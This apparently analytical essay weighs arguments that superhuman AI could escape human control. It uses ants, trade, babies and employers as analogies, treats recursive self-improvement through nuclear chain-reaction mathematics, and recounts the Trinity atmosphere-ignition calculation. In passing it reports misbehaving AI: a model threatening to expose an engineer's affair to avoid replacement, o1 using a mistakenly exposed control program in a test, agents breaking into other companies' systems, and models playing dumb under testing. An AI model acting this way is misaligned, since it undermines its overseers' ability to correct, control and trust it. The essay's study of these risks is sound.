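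The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand any explanation, while ants understand none, so no AI could be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. This is a good reply to Conitzer's thought experiment, which assumes the opposite. It is a weaker objection to premise 2, because people could eventually understand a plan and still be unable to stop it. A strong chess player can often follow an explanation of why a computer's move was good, but will still lose the next game. If an AI system took a day to produce plans that a team of experts needed a year to check, people would have to either trust it or give up most of what it offered.

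### People can talk and trade

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity are often told that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this answer misunderstands why we don't. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, or nothing we couldn't take. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for smoke behind walls, chase pests off crops, or just leave our kitchens before we poison them. People can't get most of this by force, since they can kill ants but can't make them clean a pipe.

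She estimates what it would cost to have ants clean a floor. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar, which she raises to $5 because foraging ants also feed the rest of the colony. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal carcass, so she calculates that it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that less than that falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States charge around $35 an hour. The figures are rough, and sweeping a floor is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people.

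In her view, the real obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People have no way to explain to an ant which job needs doing or what the payment would be, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. Even a little communication would let both sides gain. If people could tell the ants in a house that they would be killed if they stayed but would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left, the ants would leave. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle doesn't exist between people and AI. Even if a superhuman AI's ideas were too far beyond us, we could still understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you."

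Grace disputes the conclusion that people draw from premises 2 and 3 together, that an AI which doesn't care about people has no reason to keep them alive. Trade could give it a selfish reason. If the ants in Hawking's story had understood the builders, the builders could have asked them to move out of the valley. This argument doesn't refute premise 2, since the AI would still be the one deciding.

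Grace concedes that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI will probably at some point do everything people do, and do it better. Economists' standard answer to this worry is comparative advantage, the theory that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI system can write 1,000 reports or make 1,000 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or make 10 meals (again, the numbers are invented). The AI is 1,000 times better at reports and 100 times better at meals. It gives up one report for every meal it makes, while a person gives up only a tenth of a report. Both therefore gain if the person trades meals to the AI for anything between a tenth of a report and one report each. At half a report per meal, a person who cooks for ten hours can exchange 100 meals for 50 reports, which take the AI three minutes to write.

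| | Time without trade | Time with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Person who wants 50 reports | 50 hours | 10 hours |
| AI system that wants 100 meals | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts all of this. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he works through a similar example with two countries that make hot dogs and buns. He replies that the theorem assumes both parties go on existing.

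In the example above, the AI would never pay more than one report for a meal, because at that price it could just as well make the meal itself. One report takes it 3.6 seconds, so an hour of a person's cooking can never earn more than 36 seconds of the AI's time. If an hour of the AI's time sells for $1, the person's wage is at most one cent an hour. The theorem guarantees only that selling meals to the AI for a cent is better than not selling them. The person could eat some of the meals, but only as long as they could get ingredients, fuel and somewhere to cook. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories once they had cars, because the horses' work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

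Grace is right that nobody can steal most kinds of work, but the AI might also have a use for the land and energy that keep the person alive, and it could take those. A ten-hour day of cooking produces 100 meals, which saves the AI at most six minutes. If the land and energy could run the AI for more than six minutes a day, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. If they could run it for an hour, taking them would be worth 1,000 meals, compared with fewer than 100 from trade. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people who lived there, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than their land.

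Some optimists reply that a superhuman AI wouldn't need the Earth because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light. An AI building a shell around the sun to collect its energy would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Likewise, the small loss wouldn't by itself give an AI a reason to leave the gap.

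The same calculation also shows how little an AI would need to care about people to save them. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity would need about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might be willing to give up that much energy, though it might also have other plans for them. The size of the solar system therefore lowers how much concern developers would need to instil, but premise 3 still matters, contrary to what the optimists hope.

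Trade is a better protection while the gap in ability is small. Grace expects people to keep some niche uses for a while even if AI becomes very powerful, and while an AI needs people to run power stations and repair machines, it has a reason to trade with them. But a trading partner that would gain more by taking what we have will keep trading only while taking it is difficult or would cause the partner significant losses. Premise 2 is about a gap so large that an AI could take what we have easily and with little loss.

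### People make AI systems and can test them

Ants had no part in making humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system, train it largely on human writing and can test it before release. This is the most damaging difference because it removes the connection the ant comparison needs to support premise 3. People evolved with no reason to care about ants, but developers are trying to give AI systems a reason to care about people. By Bartha's test, the behaviour of dam builders is therefore very weak evidence about the aims of AI, and anyone who defends premise 3 needs evidence about how training works.

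The usual reply is that developers design the training but don't directly choose the aims it produces. Yudkowsky's example, in the MIRI essay, comes from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The testers asked the model to break into software on another computer and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the software that printed the text. Nobody had trained it to do this specifically, but OpenAI had rewarded it for solving difficult problems, which also taught it to look for another way when something didn't work.

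Yudkowsky expects this to get worse, because an AI that gives up easily can't cure cancer, and companies that want to sell cures will keep training their systems to be more persistent. He thinks that if one company stopped at an easygoing system, a competitor would build a more persistent one.

The o1 example is good evidence that systems do things their designers didn't foresee, but weaker evidence for premise 3, because the model was pursuing the goal it had been given and OpenAI reported that its infrastructure stayed secure. Egan's *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* mentions a 2025 case that is stronger evidence for premise 3, in which a model threatened to reveal an engineer's affair so that it wouldn't be replaced. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers during tests, were more serious than either.

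Training on human writing teaches an AI system a great deal about what people value, more than ants could have taught us about themselves. This is a real advantage, but it helps less than it seems to, because a swindler also has to know what people value. Whether the system uses this knowledge for people's benefit depends on the rest of its training.

Testing has a similar weakness, because a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently the rest of the time. According to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, Hinton thinks chatbots already play dumb sometimes to hide their abilities from researchers, and he takes this as a sign that they are conscious. Critics reply that a model can recognize a test without experiencing anything. They may well be right, but that would not make the test more reliable. It is unclear how common the problem is, since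 the evidence for situational awareness that Uuk and colleagues reviewed was weak.

Some situations are also impossible to test. Yudkowsky imagines a reader with a clever but lazy friend who doesn't seem to want to rule the universe. The reader can't conclude much from this, because nobody has ever offered the friend the universe. Similarly, developers can observe how an AI system behaves while they can switch it off, but not how it would behave if they couldn't.

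None of this proves that developers will fail, and people are in a much better position to succeed than ants ever were.

### People have not wiped out ants

One objection is that there are still a great many ants, so a large gap in ability may not be so dangerous for the weaker party. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there are 20 quadrillion ants. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) calculates that this is about 2.5 million for every person. Earlier researchers had mostly guessed the total number of insects and assumed that between 1% and 10% of them were ants. The first published figure appeared in a children's book that gave no calculation. The 2022 estimate is based on counts of ants in leaf litter from around the world, scaled up for each type of habitat.

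Fayle and Klimes think the true number of ants is probably higher, because the counts miss many that live in soil and treetops. They also note that the estimate may be too high if researchers sampled mostly undisturbed land, since ants are generally more abundant in forests than in plantations. People have modified more than half of the world's ice-free land and in doing so have probably killed enormous numbers of ants without meaning to, as in Hawking's story.

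The history of the red fire ant is a stronger objection, because people were trying to get rid of the ants. The species arrived in Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s on a ship from South America. Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013) recounts that the US Department of Agriculture first treated 2.5 million acres with the insecticide heptachlor between 1957 and 1962. This killed fire ants, but also quail, dogs, cats and millions of fish. The department then switched to another poison, mirex, at one point dropping it from Second World War bombers. The second campaign lasted 11 years, covered more than 77,000 square miles and cost close to $200 million. The biologist E. O. Wilson called the programme the "Vietnam of entomology", and by its end the ants had nearly doubled their range.

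Some scientists think the poison helped the fire ants. It often killed every kind of ant in an area, and fire ants were better than their competitors at moving back in. The University of Tennessee gives this as one reason for the failure, along with the cost of treating such a large area and the ants' ability to return from any untreated land. Imported fire ants now occupy more than 367 million acres. People also spread them by accident, since a queen can travel hundreds of miles in the roots of a garden plant.

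These facts count against premise 2 in its simplest form. People were far more capable than the ants, wanted them gone, spent a lot of money on it and failed. Superhuman AI might also find some things too difficult or expensive to be worth doing.

But the reasons the ants survived don't apply very well to people. Ants are small, live underground and breed quickly, and a few queens can replace a colony. People are large, easy to find and slow to mature, and most depend on farms and power grids that they share with millions of others. The campaign also had to stop because the poison, mirex, was harming people. According to Nautilus, 24% to 33% of Southerners ended up with it in their bodies. An AI system that didn't need clean water or healthy livestock would have less reason to hold back.

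People can also defeat invading ants when they start early. Wylie, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *How hitchhiking by fire ants, Solenopsis invicta*, report that Australia has eradicated eight of the nine fire ant invasions it has discovered. The ninth, around Brisbane, now covers more than 830,000 hectares.

Larger animals are a closer comparison with people than ants are, and many of them have fared worse beside humans. People hunted the great auk and Steller's sea cow to extinction. They also wiped out the passenger pigeon, which once numbered in the billions, so large numbers alone are not much protection. According to *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, ants now outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. This suggests that we shouldn't judge how weaker species fare beside humans by looking only at ants, though it doesn't show how much heavier the birds and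 mammals once were.

A species can also survive without controlling what happens to it. Ants, for example, have no say in where people build. The five premises lead to a loss of control, and extinction is only one possible result of that loss. The fire ants are therefore a good reason to doubt that extinction would be easy or automatic, but little reason to expect that people would still be in charge.

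### The less capable are sometimes in charge

Hinton's example of a baby that controls its mother looks like an exception to premise 2, although the mother could always walk away. He has since turned the example into a proposal. Egan reports that at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said he doesn't expect companies to succeed in keeping AI submissive, because much smarter systems will find a way around any restriction. He wants developers to give AI systems "maternal instincts", so that they care about people even once they are more powerful. TechCentral.ie, in a column that calls the metaphor sexist, quotes his later explanation that "you can't fire your mother", whereas you can fire an assistant.

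The arrangement works for babies for several reasons. Besides mothers' evolved instincts, Hinton mentions social pressure, since other people expect a mother to look after her child. Babies also grow up, so a mother doesn't have to give in to a helpless child for the rest of her life.

An AI system would have none of this automatically. Training would have to do what evolution did, although it could do so much faster and with people choosing the goal. Other AI systems might provide something like social pressure. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, Hinton said in Toronto in 2026 that only motherly AI systems could protect people from rogue ones. But people would have to remain the baby permanently, and he described the proposal as "the best I can do here, so far".

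Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build such an instinct. When asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026). Csaba Balogh, a researcher at Semmelweis University in Hungary, has since tried to build one in a very small simulated world. He reverses the roles, so that an AI "child" first learns to care from an AI "mother".

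In this world a few people sometimes get thirsty. The child can bring them water, work on a task of its own for a reward, or replace the water if someone has poisoned it. While the mother is there, she blocks harmful actions and the child learns to reproduce her judgements. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is to the person affected, including its later effects. Suppose the water is poisoned and a thirsty person can wait only two more steps. Giving them the water scores 0, working on the task scores 0.2 because it leaves no time to help safely, and replacing the water scores 1. A fixed rule removes every action that scores below one half if a better one is available, so the child replaces the water.

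This rule is stricter than a penalty. Suppose the child loses 10 points for ignoring a thirsty person. It will help if its own task earns 3 points, but not if the task later earns 100. If the rule removes the action altogether, the child can't take it, whatever the reward. With these protections in place, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trial episodes, even after the mother was gone and the child had kept learning.

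Balogh also proves that a network whose goals and inputs are unrelated to other people's welfare will learn the same behaviour whether or not it harms them. Someone has to supply the concern from outside, which agrees with premise 3. His guarantees hold only while the rule remains protected. Hinton predicts that most caring AI systems would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die, but Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism. Until someone has one, the rule is closer to the restrictions Hinton expects smarter systems to get around.

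Even if the proposal worked, people might not be in control, just as a baby can get milk but can't decide where the family lives. By the definition of loss of control used here, humanity could be safe and well looked after and still have lost control. This may be partly why the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that she disagrees with Hinton and wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. At the same conference, Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, proposed building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values.

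Employers are a more ordinary example, since a hospital owner who knows very little about surgery can still direct surgeons. This works because the surgeons need their wages, the owner can replace them or ask another surgeon for a second opinion, and courts and the police are stronger than any of them. The surgeons are also experts in only one area, so they have no special advantage in a contract dispute. Developers have similar control over today's AI systems, which they can switch off and replace. But a superhuman system would also be better than its employer at law, negotiation and computer security, and it wouldn't need a salary. People could ask another AI for a second opinion, but they would need a reason to trust that one.

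In a book published in 2026, the biophysicist Gregory Stock argues that AI would want to keep people because they are so useful. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract printed in Live Science, begins by conceding that within 200 years people might seem like ants to superhuman AI. But Stock sees little for the two to fight over, because machines work best in cold, dry conditions and would prefer space, while people live in the thin, wet layer at the surface of the Earth. He adds that people already serve AI by spending trillions of dollars on building data centres, making chips and mining rare metals for it, often working late into the night.

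Stock accepts premise 2 completely. He thinks a superhuman AI could trivially get rid of people if it wanted to. It could wait 100 years while people came to depend on it for transport, food, electricity and communication, then switch itself off without warning.

His argument is weak because, in his own scenario, people also spend those 100 years mass-producing robots and training them to do everything that humans now do. By the end, the AI would no longer need human servants, which is the limit that Butler already saw in 1863. Stock's claim that AI would prefer space doesn't remove the danger either, because AI systems will start out on Earth, where the factories and power stations are. He jokes that a cunning AI would let people believe that serving it was their own idea. If that happened, people would already have lost control, even if the AI treated them well.

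## The nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI

### Rutherford's moonshine

The animal comparisons start with a machine that is already far more capable than people. Premise 1 is that developers will build such a machine. People who defend this premise often compare AI to the nuclear chain reaction, both to warn experts who call superhuman AI impossible and to explain how AI could improve very quickly once it helps build better AI.

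On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. It annoyed him, and while crossing a street he thought of a way to get power from atoms. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and because a neutron has no electric charge, a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more. Szilard, who later helped start the American bomb project, told this story many years afterwards, so the exact timing depends on his memory.

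Stuart Russell retells the Rutherford story in *Human Compatible* and in his talks, as a reply to experts who are sure that superhuman AI won't happen. It is a fair reply, because hardly anyone alive in 1933 knew more about the nucleus than Rutherford, and he was wrong within about a day. His reasoning was sound for the method he had in mind, firing charged particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles miss, so the process uses more energy than it releases. He hadn't thought of a reaction that keeps itself going. An expert who says that today's methods can't produce superhuman AI may likewise be right about those methods but fail to anticipate a new one.

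People retell the Rutherford story because he turned out to be wrong, but most ideas that experts dismiss stay dismissed. Physicists rejected cold fusion in 1989, and nobody has built a cold fusion power station since. Experts have also been too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he didn't know of an element that would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942. The story shows that a confident denial can quickly prove wrong, but to say how often that happens, we would also have to count the denials that held up.

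### The multiplication factor

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons on average. Some escape, and other materials absorb some without splitting. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.

If k is 1.01, the number of fissions per generation grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, over 1,000 generations. If k is 0.99, it falls to about 0.00004 of its starting value. The threshold between growth and decline is exactly 1, so a 2% change in k can determine whether the reaction grows enormously or almost stops.

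A pile of uranium below the threshold still multiplies the neutrons that enter it. If k is 0.9, each fission started from outside leads on average to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten fissions. The reaction dies out when the supply of neutrons from outside stops.

Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago ran the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium, on 2 December 1942, with k at about 1.0006. More than 99% of the neutrons from fission come out immediately, and in a graphite pile each generation of them takes about a thousandth of a second. The other 0.65% or so come out seconds to a minute later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. Because k was only 0.06% above the threshold, the immediate neutrons couldn't sustain the reaction alone, so its growth depended on the delayed ones. The reaction took a minute or two to double, which gave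 the team plenty of time to push a control rod back in. If every neutron had come out immediately, it would have doubled in a little over a second.

This margin is only as large as the share of delayed neutrons. Above a k of about 1.0065, the immediate neutrons alone make the chain reaction grow, too fast for any operator to react. In January 1961, someone at SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central control rod out too far. The power surged within milliseconds, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three men on duty. Bombs are designed to produce this kind of rapid growth, and the reaction in a uranium bomb doubles about 80 times in less than a millionth of a second.

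### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

Alan Turing applied the idea to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering the objection that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile from outside. The disturbance dies away if the pile is below critical size, and he thought most human minds were like this, producing less than one idea in response to each idea they receive. He thought a few minds were above critical size and turned one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether people could make a machine that did the same. He didn't claim the comparison was a convincing argument, and called it one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

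Turing's chain reaction happens inside one mind, while I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with him on breaking German codes, described one that runs from each machine to the next. In a 1965 passage that Toby Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This idea is the origin of what people now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that improves the next ones.

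Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument shows that the first machine could design a better one, but not that later improvements would be as large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth." A nuclear pile with a k of 0.99 also has positive feedback, because each fission can cause more, but its chain reaction dies out.

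Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison with k explicit in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He wrote that there is a huge difference between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. Fermi's team added uranium and graphite slowly, but the pile's behaviour changed completely when it crossed the threshold. Yudkowsky concluded that AI might also leap ahead after years of steady research, and that the speed of the research is a poor guide to the speed of what follows. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much a system gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

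Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this into a formula. His equivalent of k is

R = χa/σ

where a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same improvement makes the next one to find. Suppose an improvement could make research 10% more productive, but only 60% of the benefit survives, while the next discoveries become 8% harder (these numbers are invented too). R is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the effects of each improvement fade. If developers can get 90% of the benefit through, R is 9/8, or about 1.13, and the effects build on one another.

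In this model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without necessarily changing R. Very fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold, and a system that has just crossed it may at first look no different from one that hasn't. R can also fall below 1 again as research gets harder. Burtsev finds that a group of companies can be above the threshold even when each company is below it, if enough of their improvements spread between them. Similarly, two pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction can sustain one when pushed together.

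### How strong the feedback is in 2026

The most direct attempt to measure the feedback comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They examine a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself, without any more people or chips, if

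return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

For the return to research they use 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the number of researchers and chips working on it have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of points AI systems gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, when training computing power grows by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. To bring the product above 1, each extra point on the index has to add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

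They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's model from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, which is what a gain of 9% per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, reported factors of 1.4 to 2, which would give only about 2% to 4% per point.

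So the feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, but the result is fragile. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The threshold is uncertain too. They cite one estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% average. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

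In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues ask what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They use a quantity called r, which compares the growth of the AI workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. As with k, the threshold is 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

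At those values, each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. This assumes that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress. The estimates of r are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible range extends below 1. They come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may be due to more chips.

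Chan and colleagues also write that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so their claim isn't a second measurement.

Chan and colleagues report figures that Anthropic published on its own research. AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the second figure, so that figure needs an independent check. Neither figure measures k, because AI could do all of a company's research and still be below the threshold if ideas became harder to find faster than the AI researchers improved.

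The writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues themselves note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Flat results are good evidence that no explosion has started, although in Burtsev's model the early stage would be hard to detect.

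Experimental evidence also suggests that AI agents do less well once people have made the easy improvements. METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers have made this training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and the AI models started from a March 2026 version that already included most of those gains. According to The Decoder, each model could spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions. Human contributors needed roughly 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, a figure METR calls very uncertain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the agent makes only the easy improvements, like a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples, research gets a boost that soon runs out, and people still have to do the rest.

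### Where the comparison breaks down

The mathematics of k applies to anything that reproduces, including improvements in AI. Fermi could measure k, but AI researchers have no equally good way to measure it for AI. His group built about thirty smaller piles to test their materials before they built the large one. As the large pile grew, they used neutron counts to calculate how many layers it would need. They could also rely on the properties of uranium and graphite staying the same from day to day.

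The return on AI research changes with every new model and every problem that researchers solve. AI companies hold most of the data needed to estimate it. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much of the companies' research budgets goes to running AI systems as researchers.

Physical limits could also keep the feedback weak. Researchers need chips to test new ideas, and they don't know whether the tests must grow as the largest models do. If so, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Companies could buy more chips with the money that better AI brings in, but factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

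The time it takes to go round the loop matters as much as the strength of the feedback. Ord shows that AI progress could approach a vertical line on a graph only if this time shrank towards zero. He expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't shorten the loop further. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which slows the feedback roughly as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. Developers can also improve a model much more quickly after it has been trained. If those quick improvements were enough to sustain the feedback by themselves, training time would no longer hold it back, just as delayed neutrons no longer held back the reaction in the Idaho reactor.

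Even strong feedback might not lead to superhuman AI as premise 1 describes it. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then become very good at improving algorithms while remaining much weaker at planning or persuasion. But premise 1 doesn't require a k above 1. A pile with a k of 0.9 turns one fission into ten, and AI below the threshold could similarly multiply the work of human researchers, who might then reach superhuman AI, though more slowly. The chain reaction is mainly an argument about speed, so someone who rejects it still has to explain why ordinary progress would stop.

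A fast rise wouldn't by itself show that people had lost control. Reactor operators raise k above 1 to start up, then bring it back to 1 at the power they want. But speed makes control harder because people have less time to notice mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to find faults in it, and that an AI system with harmful aims could corrupt the systems it helps to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. These are reasons to take premise 5 more seriously, since larger jumps between models leave fewer chances to learn from a smaller failure.

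Unlike neutrons, an AI system might also resist its equivalent of a control rod. That would make it harder to control than a reactor, even if it improved slowly. Whether it would resist depends on its aims, which k does not measure.

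## Estimating the chance of catastrophe before the first atomic test

Other operators can learn from a reactor accident like the one in Idaho, but Premise 5 concerns failures that leave nobody able to learn from them. The usual example from nuclear history is the first atomic test, Trinity, which the United States carried out in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on a petition about AI that the physicists thought this might happen "but chose to run a test detonation anyways". He feared that AI developers would take similar risks. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* replies that the physicists had settled the question before the test.

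### Why the air doesn't burn

The physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Atomic nuclei repel each other, but in a very hot gas they can collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. A bomb would heat the surrounding air, which is mostly nitrogen. If fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world.

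Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Teller recalled in a Web of Stories interview that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the group a separate place to work. Hans Bethe, who would lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1982 interview that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes the interview.

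Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full answer in a report called LA-602. They dated it August 1946, a year after the test, and it stayed secret until 1973. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein says he thinks the physicists reasoned in much the same way before the test, but he isn't certain.

The calculation compares the energy that a region of burning air gains with the energy it loses. The gain comes from fusion. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The loss comes from electrons, which break away from their atoms in very hot air. Whenever an electron swerves near a nucleus it gives off radiation, and because air is transparent to this radiation, the energy escapes. The fire can spread only if

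energy gained per second ÷ energy lost per second > 1

so this ratio plays the same part as the multiplication factor in a reactor.

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei fuse every time they hit each other hard enough, and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 million electronvolts. Later measurements suggest that the true fusion rate is at most half what they assumed.

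Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In cooler air they were thousands of times larger. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest the losses were 1.6 times the gains, which puts the ratio described above at about 0.6.

The physicists called the shrinking margin "disquieting", but the factor of 1.6 applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), who had published a simpler version of the argument that March, put the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. The hot region would also have to be about 57 metres in radius, because the fast helium nuclei travel that far before passing on their energy. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* estimates that heating such a sphere would have taken about 100 million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. In a larger region, the radiation would pick up more energy from the electrons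 on its way out, cooling the air even faster.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident on the last page of LA-602. They thought there was still a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way. They added that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

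*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported a new calculation by the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Batzel directed. It assumed a 375-megaton explosion, a greatly inflated rate for nitrogen-nitrogen fusion, and rates at least ten times the measured ones for all other reactions. In the calculation, the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. According to Restricted Data, two Livermore physicists calculated in 1979 that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

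### Compton's limit

The story became widely known in 1959, when *The American Weekly* published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it. Compton told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. He said it would have been better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

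Many later accounts, including Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, give the limit as one in three million. The similar-looking figure of three in a million is nine times larger. Buck's article is the source for both, so three in a million is the better version.

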